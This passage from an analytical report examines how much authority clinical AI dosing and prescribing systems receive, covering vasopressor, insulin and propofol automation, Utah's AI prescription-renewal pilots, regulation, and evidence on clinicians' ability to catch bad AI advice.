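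VASSPR's board reviewed safety every six months. It formally checked efficacy once, in January 2025, using data from the first eight months, and recommended continuing the trial. The investigators had chosen the Haybittle–Peto rule, which in its usual form stops a trial early only if chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed less than about one time in a thousand. In a trial with 500 patients in each group and mortality near 30%, the rule requires a mortality difference of roughly 9.5 percentage points, compared with 5.7 under the ordinary 5% standard.

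So a board that follows the strict rule may let the trial go on despite a gap of eight percentage points, which is 40 deaths among 500 patients, because early gaps often shrink and a trial stopped too soon may persuade nobody, as happened with ECMO. This reasoning is much stronger for apparent benefit than for apparent harm. Stopping early for benefit risks spreading a useless system to thousands of patients, while stopping early for harm risks only the loss of a system that nobody yet relies on. The board should therefore accept weaker evidence when stopping for harm. In the Japanese trial of blood-pressure targets, the difference would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. That would not have met the one-in-a-thousand standard, but few people would want the high target to have continued until the difference met it.

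Death counts are too slow to protect the first patients. Suppose about 30% of patients normally die and the trial pauses if 11 of the first 20 do. A harmless system would trigger a pause by chance less than 2% of the time, but a system that raised mortality to 50% would trigger one only 41% of the time. The early safeguards therefore have to act on signs staff can see at once: a recommendation above the agreed cap, a missing blood-pressure feed, a new irregular heart rhythm after a dose increase, or doctors refusing the advice more often than expected from the silent trial. Any of these can pause enrolment while someone reviews the cases.

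The protocol also has to cover patients who are on the software's dose when the trial stops. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, and a patient whose circulation depends on 0.30 µg/kg/min could collapse if a nurse turned the pump back to 0.10 all at once. Her doctors would take over the dosing and lower it in small steps while watching her blood pressure.

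## Deciding what the system may do without a clinician's approval

A successful trial of a learned dosing system is evidence only for using it with the same authority it had in the trial. If doctors saw every recommendation and refused one in ten, the patients received a mixture of the software's doses and the doctors' corrections. Zhao calls this a joint policy of human and machine. Connecting the same software directly to a pump would create a different, untested policy.

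### Five levels of authority

The table applies five levels of authority to the woman with the perforated bowel, whose doctors are giving 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine while the software recommends 0.30.

| Level | What the software does | What the doctor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Show predicted outcomes | Displays her estimated survival on 0.10 and on 0.30 | Choose a dose and order it |
| Recommend a dose | Displays "0.30" | Accept, change or ignore it |
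| Act after approval | Prepares the pump to give 0.30 | Confirm before anything changes |
| Act unless stopped | Announces 0.30 and starts it ten minutes later | Notice, and object in time |
| Act alone | Sets the pump to 0.30 and records the change | Supervise, and take over if something goes wrong |

The largest step is from "act after approval" to "act unless stopped", because it changes what happens when the doctor is busy with another patient. The dose stays at 0.10 if the software needs her approval, but triples if the software can act unless she stops it. Neither rule is always safer, since a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing could die before anyone approves a new dose.

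A hospital can also mix the levels. It could let the software change the dose by up to 0.02 µg/kg/min by itself, require approval for larger changes, and forbid doses above a fixed cap. Zhao warns that limiting only the average harm may not be enough when a rare error is severe, and suggests limits on individual actions.

### What should move a decision up or down

Fast feedback is a reason to give the software more authority, because someone can correct a mistake before it does more harm. But the feedback has to be about the outcome that matters, which in septic shock is survival rather than blood pressure.

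Whether an error's effects can be reversed is a separate consideration. Nobody can remove insulin once a pump has delivered it, but a person whose blood sugar is falling can drink juice to raise it. Noticing an error quickly doesn't help much if it has no such remedy.

The size of a single error matters too. A system that makes many small adjustments can be wrong often without doing much harm, unless its errors all raise the dose or all lower it. A faulty sensor can cause such one-sided errors, so the limits must cover the total dose over an hour or a day as well as each adjustment.

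The software also needs to measure its goal. A controller can keep blood sugar in a range because it has a sensor for blood sugar, but no sensor measures whether a patient would accept a higher risk of disability for a better chance of survival.

A doctor's absence doesn't make the software any more accurate, but it changes the alternative to automatic dosing. If a doctor can come within five minutes, the alternative is a dose she has considered, but if nobody can come until morning, it may be eight hours on a dose that no longer suits the patient.

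A hospital should not add these considerations up like points, since fast feedback does not compensate for an error that kills.

### Insulin every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and a controller uses the readings to adjust an insulin pump. If someone had to approve a dose after every reading, and each approval took 30 seconds, the approvals would take nearly two and a half hours a day. About 96 of the requests would arrive during eight hours of sleep.

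Sue Brown, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues reported the main American trial in 2019. They randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or over to six months with either a closed-loop system (112 people) or a sensor and pump without closed-loop control (56 people). The share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or more than two and a half hours a day.

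Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, though with 112 people the true six-month rate could still be as high as 2.6%. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the pump's infusion set failed. The controller cannot detect whether the insulin it doses reaches the body.

The controller, sold as Control-IQ, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If predicted glucose is low, the controller reduces or stops background insulin. If predicted glucose is high, it can give an extra correction dose, at most once an hour and at 60% of the calculated amount.

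Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and a faulty sensor leads the controller to predict 220 when the true figure is 120. A full correction to the target of 110 would be 2.2 units, which would lower their glucose to 10 mg/dL and could kill them. Sixty per cent of that is about 1.3 units, which would lower it to about 54, too low but usually treatable with sugar. The hourly limit also gives the person time to notice before the next correction.

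The user still enters meals into the pump, and if the sensor fails, the pump returns to a preprogrammed background rate. So the device acts alone only on the steps that nobody could approve one by one.

Engineers wrote most of Control-IQ's rules from a model of how insulin acts. The trial is therefore good evidence for automating this decision, but it doesn't show that a policy learned from hospital records would do as well. A developer could put a learned policy inside the same limits but would have to run a new trial.

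### Propofol during an operation

Propofol keeps a patient unconscious during surgery. Closed-loop systems usually adjust the dose using the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from electrical activity in the brain. Lower numbers mean deeper anaesthesia, and anaesthetists generally aim for 40 to 60.

Ngai Liu and colleagues reported a randomised trial of closed-loop propofol control in 2006, with 164 surgical patients. The index of anaesthetic depth stayed between 40 and 60 for 89% of the time with the controller and 70% when anaesthetists adjusted the propofol themselves. Most of the improvement came from avoiding excessive depth, as patients spent 8% of the time below 40 with the controller and 26% without it.

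If the controller reconsidered the anaesthetic dose every ten seconds, a two-hour operation would require 720 approvals. An anaesthetist who gave them would have little attention left for bleeding or a blocked airway. The usual safeguards are a lowest and highest permitted drug concentration, a rule for holding the dose steady when the brain signal is poor, and a switch to manual control. A doctor also stays in the room throughout. The software can therefore change the dose without approval each time and still be supervised very closely.

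The controller still only holds a number steady. Timothy Short and colleagues (2019) randomised 6,644 older patients having major surgery to a target index of 50 or 35. Within a year, 6.5% of patients in the 50 group and 7.2% in the 35 group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. A machine that holds the index at 50 is doing its job well, but the evidence does not show that its precision saves lives. This lack of evidence matters less in anaesthesia than in shock, because propofol's immediate purpose is to keep the patient unconscious, and the index tracks that fairly well.

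### Holding a blood pressure and choosing a dose

Vasopressor treatment involves two decisions, and a system should have a different level of authority over each. One is how to hold blood pressure at a target the doctor has chosen. This resembles propofol dosing, since blood pressure responds within minutes and a monitor measures it continuously. Alexandre Joosten and colleagues tested a computer-assisted system in 38 surgical patients in 2021. It adjusted norepinephrine automatically and advised on fluid, and it cut the median share of the operation that patients spent with low blood pressure from 21.5% to 1.2%. The trial was small and the patients did not have septic shock, but it is a reasonable basis for testing such a controller in intensive care.

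A learned system such as the AI Clinician makes the other decision, which is how much treatment gives the patient the best chance of surviving.

| | Insulin | Propofol | Norepinephrine to hold a chosen pressure | Norepinephrine dose learned from survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the result appears | Minutes to hours | Minutes | Minutes | Up to 90 days later |
| Remedy for an error | Sugar, or more insulin | Change the infusion | Change the infusion | None for a death |
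| Size of one error | Small, with an hourly limit | Small, within a set range | Small, with a dose cap | Up to four hours on the wrong dose |
| Measure of the goal | Close to what matters | Fairly close | Exact for pressure, poor for survival | None until it is too late |
| Time to approve each change | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows that the main reason for automating the learned dose, reducing doctors' workload, doesn't apply. With one decision per patient every four hours, doctors in a 12-bed unit would have 72 to make a day even if all their patients were in shock at once, and these are among the most important decisions they make. Four hours is also long enough for a wrong dose to do serious damage. If 0.30 is wrong for the woman, she gets 3.3 mg more norepinephrine than she needed before the software next sets the dose.

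So a learned system for septic shock should recommend a dose, or at most give it after a clinician approves, while a conventional controller could keep the pressure within limits. The hospital must also decide which of the two controls the pump. With a target of 60–65 mmHg, the pressure controller would keep the woman's dose close to 0.10. If her doctor accepted a recommendation of 0.30, the doctor would have to switch the controller off or raise its target. Otherwise the controller would soon lower the dose again.

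Hospitals with no intensive care doctor at night have a better case for automation, because a recommendation that nobody reads until morning is useless. But the evidence for 0.30 is no stronger at night, and without a doctor there, the hospital also lacks the person most likely to notice that the software is using a wrong weight or readings from a disconnected pressure line. The hospital could shorten the delay without letting the software act alone by having a nurse approve small changes within an agreed range and call a remote doctor about larger ones.

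"Act unless stopped" suits this decision badly because it depends on someone paying attention when staff are busiest. Faults are also harder to handle than they are with insulin. An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor can return to a programmed background rate, but no programmed rate of norepinephrine stays safe for long in a patient whose condition is changing. A norepinephrine pump can only hold the last dose and sound an alarm, so someone must be close enough to respond.

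Approval protects the patient only if the doctor can recognise a bad recommendation, which is far from certain.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has put a staged transfer of authority into practice with ordinary outpatients. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes the programme, announced on 6 January 2026, as the first state-approved one of its kind in the country. Doctronic's chatbot confirms the patient's identity, finds the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is one of about 190 on its list. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

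In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the software sends renewals directly and doctors review them soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) puts the first phase at 250 requests in each group of medicines and the second at 1,000. Utah had originally set the first phase at 250 prescriptions in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The change was sensible, because 250 safe renewals of cholesterol tablets are little evidence that the software can safely renew blood thinners.

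Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter asking for the programme to be halted. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report (Perrone, 2026), dates the letter to March, but the board dated it 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that each refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who don't get this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

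The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the programme was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every refill. That answers the objection only for the first phase, which is meant to decide whether doctors can stop reviewing every refill. The members' clinical concerns apply most to what comes after that phase.

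Supporters of the programme point to the harm done when patients run out of medicine. A renewal costs $4 and can take a minute, which helps people who have no doctor nearby or cannot take time off work. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers everyone who fails to take a drug for any reason, so faster refills could prevent only some of those deaths. Still, a fair assessment would compare the programme with what happens to refill requests now, including hurried approvals and lapsed prescriptions, rather than with an ideal consultation.

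The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave Perrone the best counterexample. Blood thinners are on the list, but they become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit. A chatbot that relies on the patient's answers will miss an ulcer that the patient doesn't mention. In May, the state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make the programme conditional on access to the patient's health record. Officials later listed better record requirements among the improvements in their slides for the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

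Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. At that point the only publication about Doctronic's technology was a company paper on diagnosis, in which the software matched human doctors in 80% of 500 consultations. That result is not evidence that refills are safe, and because diagnosis is harder than renewal, it doesn't show that they are unsafe.

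The results since then are mildly reassuring. According to the state's slides, reviewing clinicians agreed with the software as often as with one another. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, and outside testers had found ways to exploit the system. Nonalgorithmic reports, from data the company gave the state, that the software completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests made from January to September. That fits a remark by Zach Boyd, head of the state's AI office, that the chatbot often refers uncontroversial cases to doctors.

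Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Even if 600 renewals had caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be one in 200. The company may also never hear about a patient who bleeds at home and goes to a hospital where staff don't know about the chatbot. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and the state office had to decide whether to extend it. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients on 19 November.

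### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and authorised software from Nolla Health to issue initial prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve each prescription before the patient gets the drug. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the software prescribes without prior approval and a doctor reviews every case at least weekly. In the third, the software still prescribes without prior approval, but doctors review only a monthly sample of 10%, along with every side effect and every case the software refers to a doctor.

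Judged by reversibility and the size of possible errors, the case for automation is stronger for a first acne prescription than for the hundredth refill of a blood thinner, even though starting a treatment sounds like a bigger step than renewing one. The software can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and the state excludes children, pregnant or breastfeeding patients and people with severe acne. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient can see the irritation and stop using it, whereas a renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal haemorrhage without warning.

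To advance, Nolla Health needs 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs under another Utah pilot, needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. That permits at most four disagreements. But an agreement rate counts refusing a harmless refill the same as approving a dangerous one, so the severity of the disagreements matters more than their number. Utah has Doctronic's disagreements graded for risk, and those in the early reports ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

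This offers little support for automatic dosing in septic shock. A refill continues a dose that a doctor chose and the patient has already taken. The patient is awake, can report a problem and can usually wait a day for a human. Utah's office says it becomes less willing to test software as the harm from a wrong answer grows and gets harder to undo. It has kept emergency care and unstable patients out of its pilots, which would exclude the woman with the perforated bowel.

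### What the law requires

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decisions can fall outside the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) medical device rules if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from monitoring equipment. FDA guidance has also treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, because the clinician has too little time to check the reasoning.

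In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, in particular for some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A hospital should still expect a vasopressor system to count as a device, even if it only makes recommendations, because it uses a stream of blood-pressure readings, advises in an emergency, and follows a policy with 750 patient states that nobody at the bedside can easily review. Software that controls a pump is a device in any case.

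Doctronic can't easily use the exemption either, because its chatbot deals directly with patients. Its executives told Perrone that they regard the service as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Utah can waive its own rules for the company but not federal ones.

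In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions is a medical device, and it falls into the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of such systems. Developers must design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

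That duty doesn't require a clinician to approve every dose, so a closed-loop insulin pump can comply if its user can see what it is doing and switch it off. The law leaves open whether a vasopressor system should wait for approval. An amendment has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 August 2028 for medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A European hospital that installs a dosing system before then will have to write its own oversight requirements into the purchase contract.

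## What a clinician who reviews each dose can and cannot catch

Habli and colleagues describe the dilemma facing a doctor who has to approve every recommendation. She can either work out the dose herself, which leaves the software little to add, or accept its advice blindly. They add that nobody can establish the software's safety in isolation, because the doctor is also part of the system that treats the patient.

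Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist only has to look at the spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted diagnosis, suggests that this may be why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis.

A doctor reviewing a vasopressor dose has no visible spot to examine, but she can still check for facts that the software lacks. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid that a patient loses in ways no electronic record captures. The software may recommend more fluid than the patient lost, while the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. She may also recognise a wildly abnormal blood result as a laboratory mistake. She can catch such errors without knowing the best dose, but a dose that is wrong even though all the facts behind it are right is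 much harder to catch.

The doctor treating the woman with the perforated bowel can compare 0.30 µg/kg/min only with the usual doses. An unusual dose could come from a mistyped weight or a real discovery, so if she rejects every dose that looks unusual, she removes any benefit from the software along with its errors. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma" in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The software's advice may be better on average and still be wrong for some patients, and its users have no way to tell which.

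### The Imperial College simulation

Festor and colleagues, who include developers of the AI Clinician, tested how well doctors catch bad advice. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each patient, the doctors prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

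The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Of the 228 that the doctors saw, 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe, meaning extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%), or 92% if a request for senior help also counts as a catch. The higher figure is slightly overstated, because doctors had asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation. But they asked in 57% of cases after an unsafe recommendation and 36% after a safe one, so the advice did prompt some requests. Junior doctors asked for help far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%).

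The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. They had started from widely different doses despite having the same information, so even a reasonable recommendation was bound to look wrong to some of them.

Colleagues had a small influence. On one unsafe recommendation, the nurse followed a script to argue against each doctor's decision. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

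Eye-tracking glasses recorded where half the doctors looked. These doctors looked at the software's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't go back to the monitor or chart to find out what was wrong. They also didn't look significantly more at the four explanations displayed with the advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report an average of 94 glances at each explanation in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, and warn that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference. Most likely, the doctors recognised the unsafe doses by their size.

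These were good conditions for catching errors. The researchers chose doses that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the 83%. The doctors had no time pressure and no other patients. They had been told that nobody had yet tested the software prospectively, they committed to their own dose before seeing the advice, and a third of the advice they saw was dangerous. A doctor at four in the morning who has just seen 50 sensible recommendations in a row is likely to be less alert.

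### What review does to 1,000 recommendations

Suppose that 2% of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and that doctors stop the same proportions as in the simulation.

| | Stopped | Followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Safe | 284 | 696 | 980 |

The doctors let only three unsafe doses through, but only about one in 18 of the 301 recommendations they stopped was unsafe.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how the software compares with usual care, which patients get when a doctor stops the advice. Suppose a safe recommendation improves survival by $b$ percentage points on average, and an unsafe one reduces it by $h$. Review prevents 17 harms of size $h$ and gives up 284 benefits of size $b$, so it helps patients overall only if

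$$17h > 284b, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad h > 17b.$$

If safe advice adds half a percentage point, review is worthwhile when an unsafe dose does more than about 8.5 points of harm, which an extreme dosing error could well do. If safe advice adds three points, the gain the software predicts for the woman, an unsafe dose would have to do about 50 points of harm. The threshold is higher for better software because patients lose more when doctors reject its safe advice.

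This calculation optimistically assumes that doctors reject safe advice at random. They are more likely to reject the recommendations that differ most from their own practice. Suppose that 700 of the 980 safe recommendations match what the doctor would have ordered anyway, so any benefit comes from the other 280. If those 280 are among the 284 that doctors reject, patients get usual care, except for the three who get an unsafe dose. A trial under these conditions would show no benefit even if the software's doses were better.

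If the software is no better than usual care, the 284 rejections waste only the doctors' time, and review is clearly worth having. But the three patients who get unsafe doses would have been safer without the software, so review limits the harm from a useless system without making it worth installing.

Doctors should freely reject the software's unusual doses until a trial has shown that those doses help. After that, rejecting them as freely could kill patients, and doctors can't tell from their own experience of reviewing doses when that point has come.

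### Rejected advice can still change the dose

Doctors do more with a suggested dose than accept or reject it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each read 16 written cases. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, the AI Clinician's suggestion, or that suggestion with a list of the factors that had influenced it most.

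On average, doctors who saw the AI's suggestion prescribed doses that differed from unadvised doctors' doses by 90 mL an hour of fluid and 0.05 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. Seeing other doctors' doses had a slightly smaller effect, though chance could explain the difference. A shift of 0.05 would raise the woman's vasopressor dose from 0.10 to 0.15 µg/kg/min, which neither her doctor nor the software would have chosen alone.

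Bad advice can have this effect too. In the Imperial simulation, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, mainly because the unsafe doses were much further from their own. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to be those who also asked for senior help, which would provide some protection.

A partial shift can also be an improvement. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases each. Each physician saw one of three kinds of software advice, except on one case that had no advice for comparison. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the software's advice.

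| Advice shown | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The software's recommendations for these cases were poor, but physicians who saw a single recommendation chose much better treatments than the software recommended. When the advice was bad, they often chose a similar treatment, for example by accepting the fluid and changing the vasopressor, and the experts often favoured that treatment. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

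This weakens the first half of Habli and colleagues' dilemma, since a doctor who thinks for herself may still benefit from advice that makes her reconsider. But the improvement over no advice, from 47.1% to 56.3%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The experts' ratings also reflect customary practice, though in a refined form, so if the software had found a better treatment that none of the five experts believed in, the study would have counted it as an error.

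The same study suggests that doctors will need to overrule the software most in the hardest cases. In an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 past patients, the software's policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment overall. It scored lower among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, although the uncertainty interval included no difference.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82%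 and 46%.

Those results are far worse than the Imperial simulation's 83%, but both the tasks and the errors were different. A wrong mammogram category can look plausible, whereas a huge overdose of norepinephrine doesn't. Doctors reviewing doses would probably catch fewer moderate errors than extreme ones, but no experiment has yet measured the difference.

Training in AI may not be enough to protect physicians from a model's bad advice. Sánchez also reports a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of such training, could consult a language model on six cases. Those whose model was set up to give wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. Because all the participants were trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

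Agreement with the software can also mislead a doctor. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that "false confirmation", where software supports a clinician's mistaken first judgement and the clinician looks no further, affects 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the software are. This is a particular danger with systems that learn from doctors' records and stick to common doses, because they can repeat doctors' mistakes. If the woman's team and the software both wrongly chose 0.10, a rule that required review only for disagreements would not trigger one.

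In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether experience would correct these errors. They had physicians treat 60 imaginary patients, one after another, for an invented disease, and told them that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was false. After each decision, the physicians saw whether the patient recovered.

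In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, but the physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

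Following the advice made it harder to discover that it was wrong. A physician who treats 89% of 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about three untreated, too few for a useful comparison. The task was artificial, and trusting a classification is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about a disease. But these physicians saw quick, clear results from patients who differed only in their label. Intensive care doctors are even less likely to notice that a dosing system is wrong, because their results come more slowly and their patients differ in many ways.

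### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on software may also lose some of the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps on the screen. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

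Sánchez points out that a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal trend could explain the fall. A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the software (39.5%, up from 31.9%), but kept none of the gain after adjustment for the mix of patients.

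The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that removes its software more than one that keeps it running and expects doctors to catch its mistakes.

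Both studies concern detecting something on a screen, not choosing a dose. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that researchers had rarely examined loss of skill and had not tested it systematically in prospective studies. Loss of skill would be hard to measure in vasopressor dosing because nobody can confirm that 0.10 was the right dose, the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. If doctors' unaided doses changed after a year with the software, the hospital couldn't tell whether the doctors had lost skill or learned something.

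Reviewers' idea of a normal dose might also change. After a few years, some doctors in the unit would never have dosed norepinephrine without the software, and they would have learned what is normal partly from its recommendations. Reviewers who compare the software's advice with usual practice would then catch fewer of its errors.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation is supposed to help a doctor tell good advice from bad. In Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 experiment, adding one made almost no difference to the doses doctors chose, and doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice. But a good explanation should make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, which could leave the average unchanged, so this result isn't decisive. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes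 more direct evidence from a randomised study of diagnosis, in which a deliberately biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy.

Some doctors in the 2023 experiment complained that the factors listed in the explanations made no physiological sense. An implausible explanation could be a sign of bad advice, or it could accurately describe a pattern that the software has found and doctors don't know about. A wrong dose, meanwhile, may come with an explanation that agrees with the textbooks. A doctor who judges the explanation by its plausibility is again comparing the advice with usual practice.

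Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They argue that doctors can responsibly use software they can't explain if its developers tested it well and the patient resembles those in the data. Supporters of this view point out that doctors prescribe many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Critics reply that software can fail when another hospital in the same city adopts it, whereas a drug's effects carry over more reliably.

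Doctors accept drugs whose workings are unexplained because the drugs have produced good results in patients. The same reasoning supports an unexplained dosing system that has improved survival in a trial, but not one that has only been scored on old records. An explanation of how the system works can't replace results in patients, and doctors need an explanation less once they have those results.

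Information that staff can verify would probably be more useful for review. The screen could list the weight, blood pressure and lactate that the software used, with the time of each reading, so that a nurse could spot a weight of 70 kg entered as 170. It could also show how many similar patients had received band 4 and how uncertain the estimated gain was.

### Changing what the reviewer has to do

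A screen that showed predicted survival for each dose, such as 70% at 0.10 and 73% at 0.30, would let the woman's doctor see how small the difference is. The closest test of this is the "options to consider" display in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment. Physicians did no better with it than with no advice, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". But if the predictions are that close, the doctor should know. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing one recommendation first and the alternatives on request. That seems sensible unless the options involve different risks of death and disability, in which case the doctor needs to see the outcomes from the start.

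**Limits on dose changes.** A cap on each change would block the extreme errors that doctors already catch best, and leave them to find the moderate ones. The cap would still help when the doctor is tired or busy. But it would also block large changes that would have helped, and it wouldn't stop small changes from adding up to a large one. With a cap of 0.05 every four hours, the woman's dose could go from 0.10 to 0.30 in four steps over 12 hours, and no single step would alarm anyone. The cap should therefore also limit the total change since a doctor last chose a dose independently.

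The senior doctors in the simulation seldom asked for help, so the hospital should require a second opinion on large departures, whatever the first doctor's rank. If one recommendation in ten were a large departure, a 12-bed unit making 72 dosing decisions a day would need about seven second opinions each day.

The hospital also has to decide what happens when the two doctors disagree. The table applies the simulation's rates to the same 1,000 recommendations, assuming two doctors review each one and judge independently.

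| Rule | Unsafe stopped, of 20 | Safe stopped, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor decides | 17 | 284 |
| Either of two doctors can stop the dose | 19 | 486 |
| Both doctors must agree to stop the dose | 14 | 82 |

Letting either doctor stop the dose suits a system that nobody has shown to be better than usual care. Requiring both to agree before stopping it preserves far more of a good system's advice but lets six unsafe doses through instead of three. Colleagues share training and habits, so the gains and losses from adding a second doctor would both be smaller than the table suggests.

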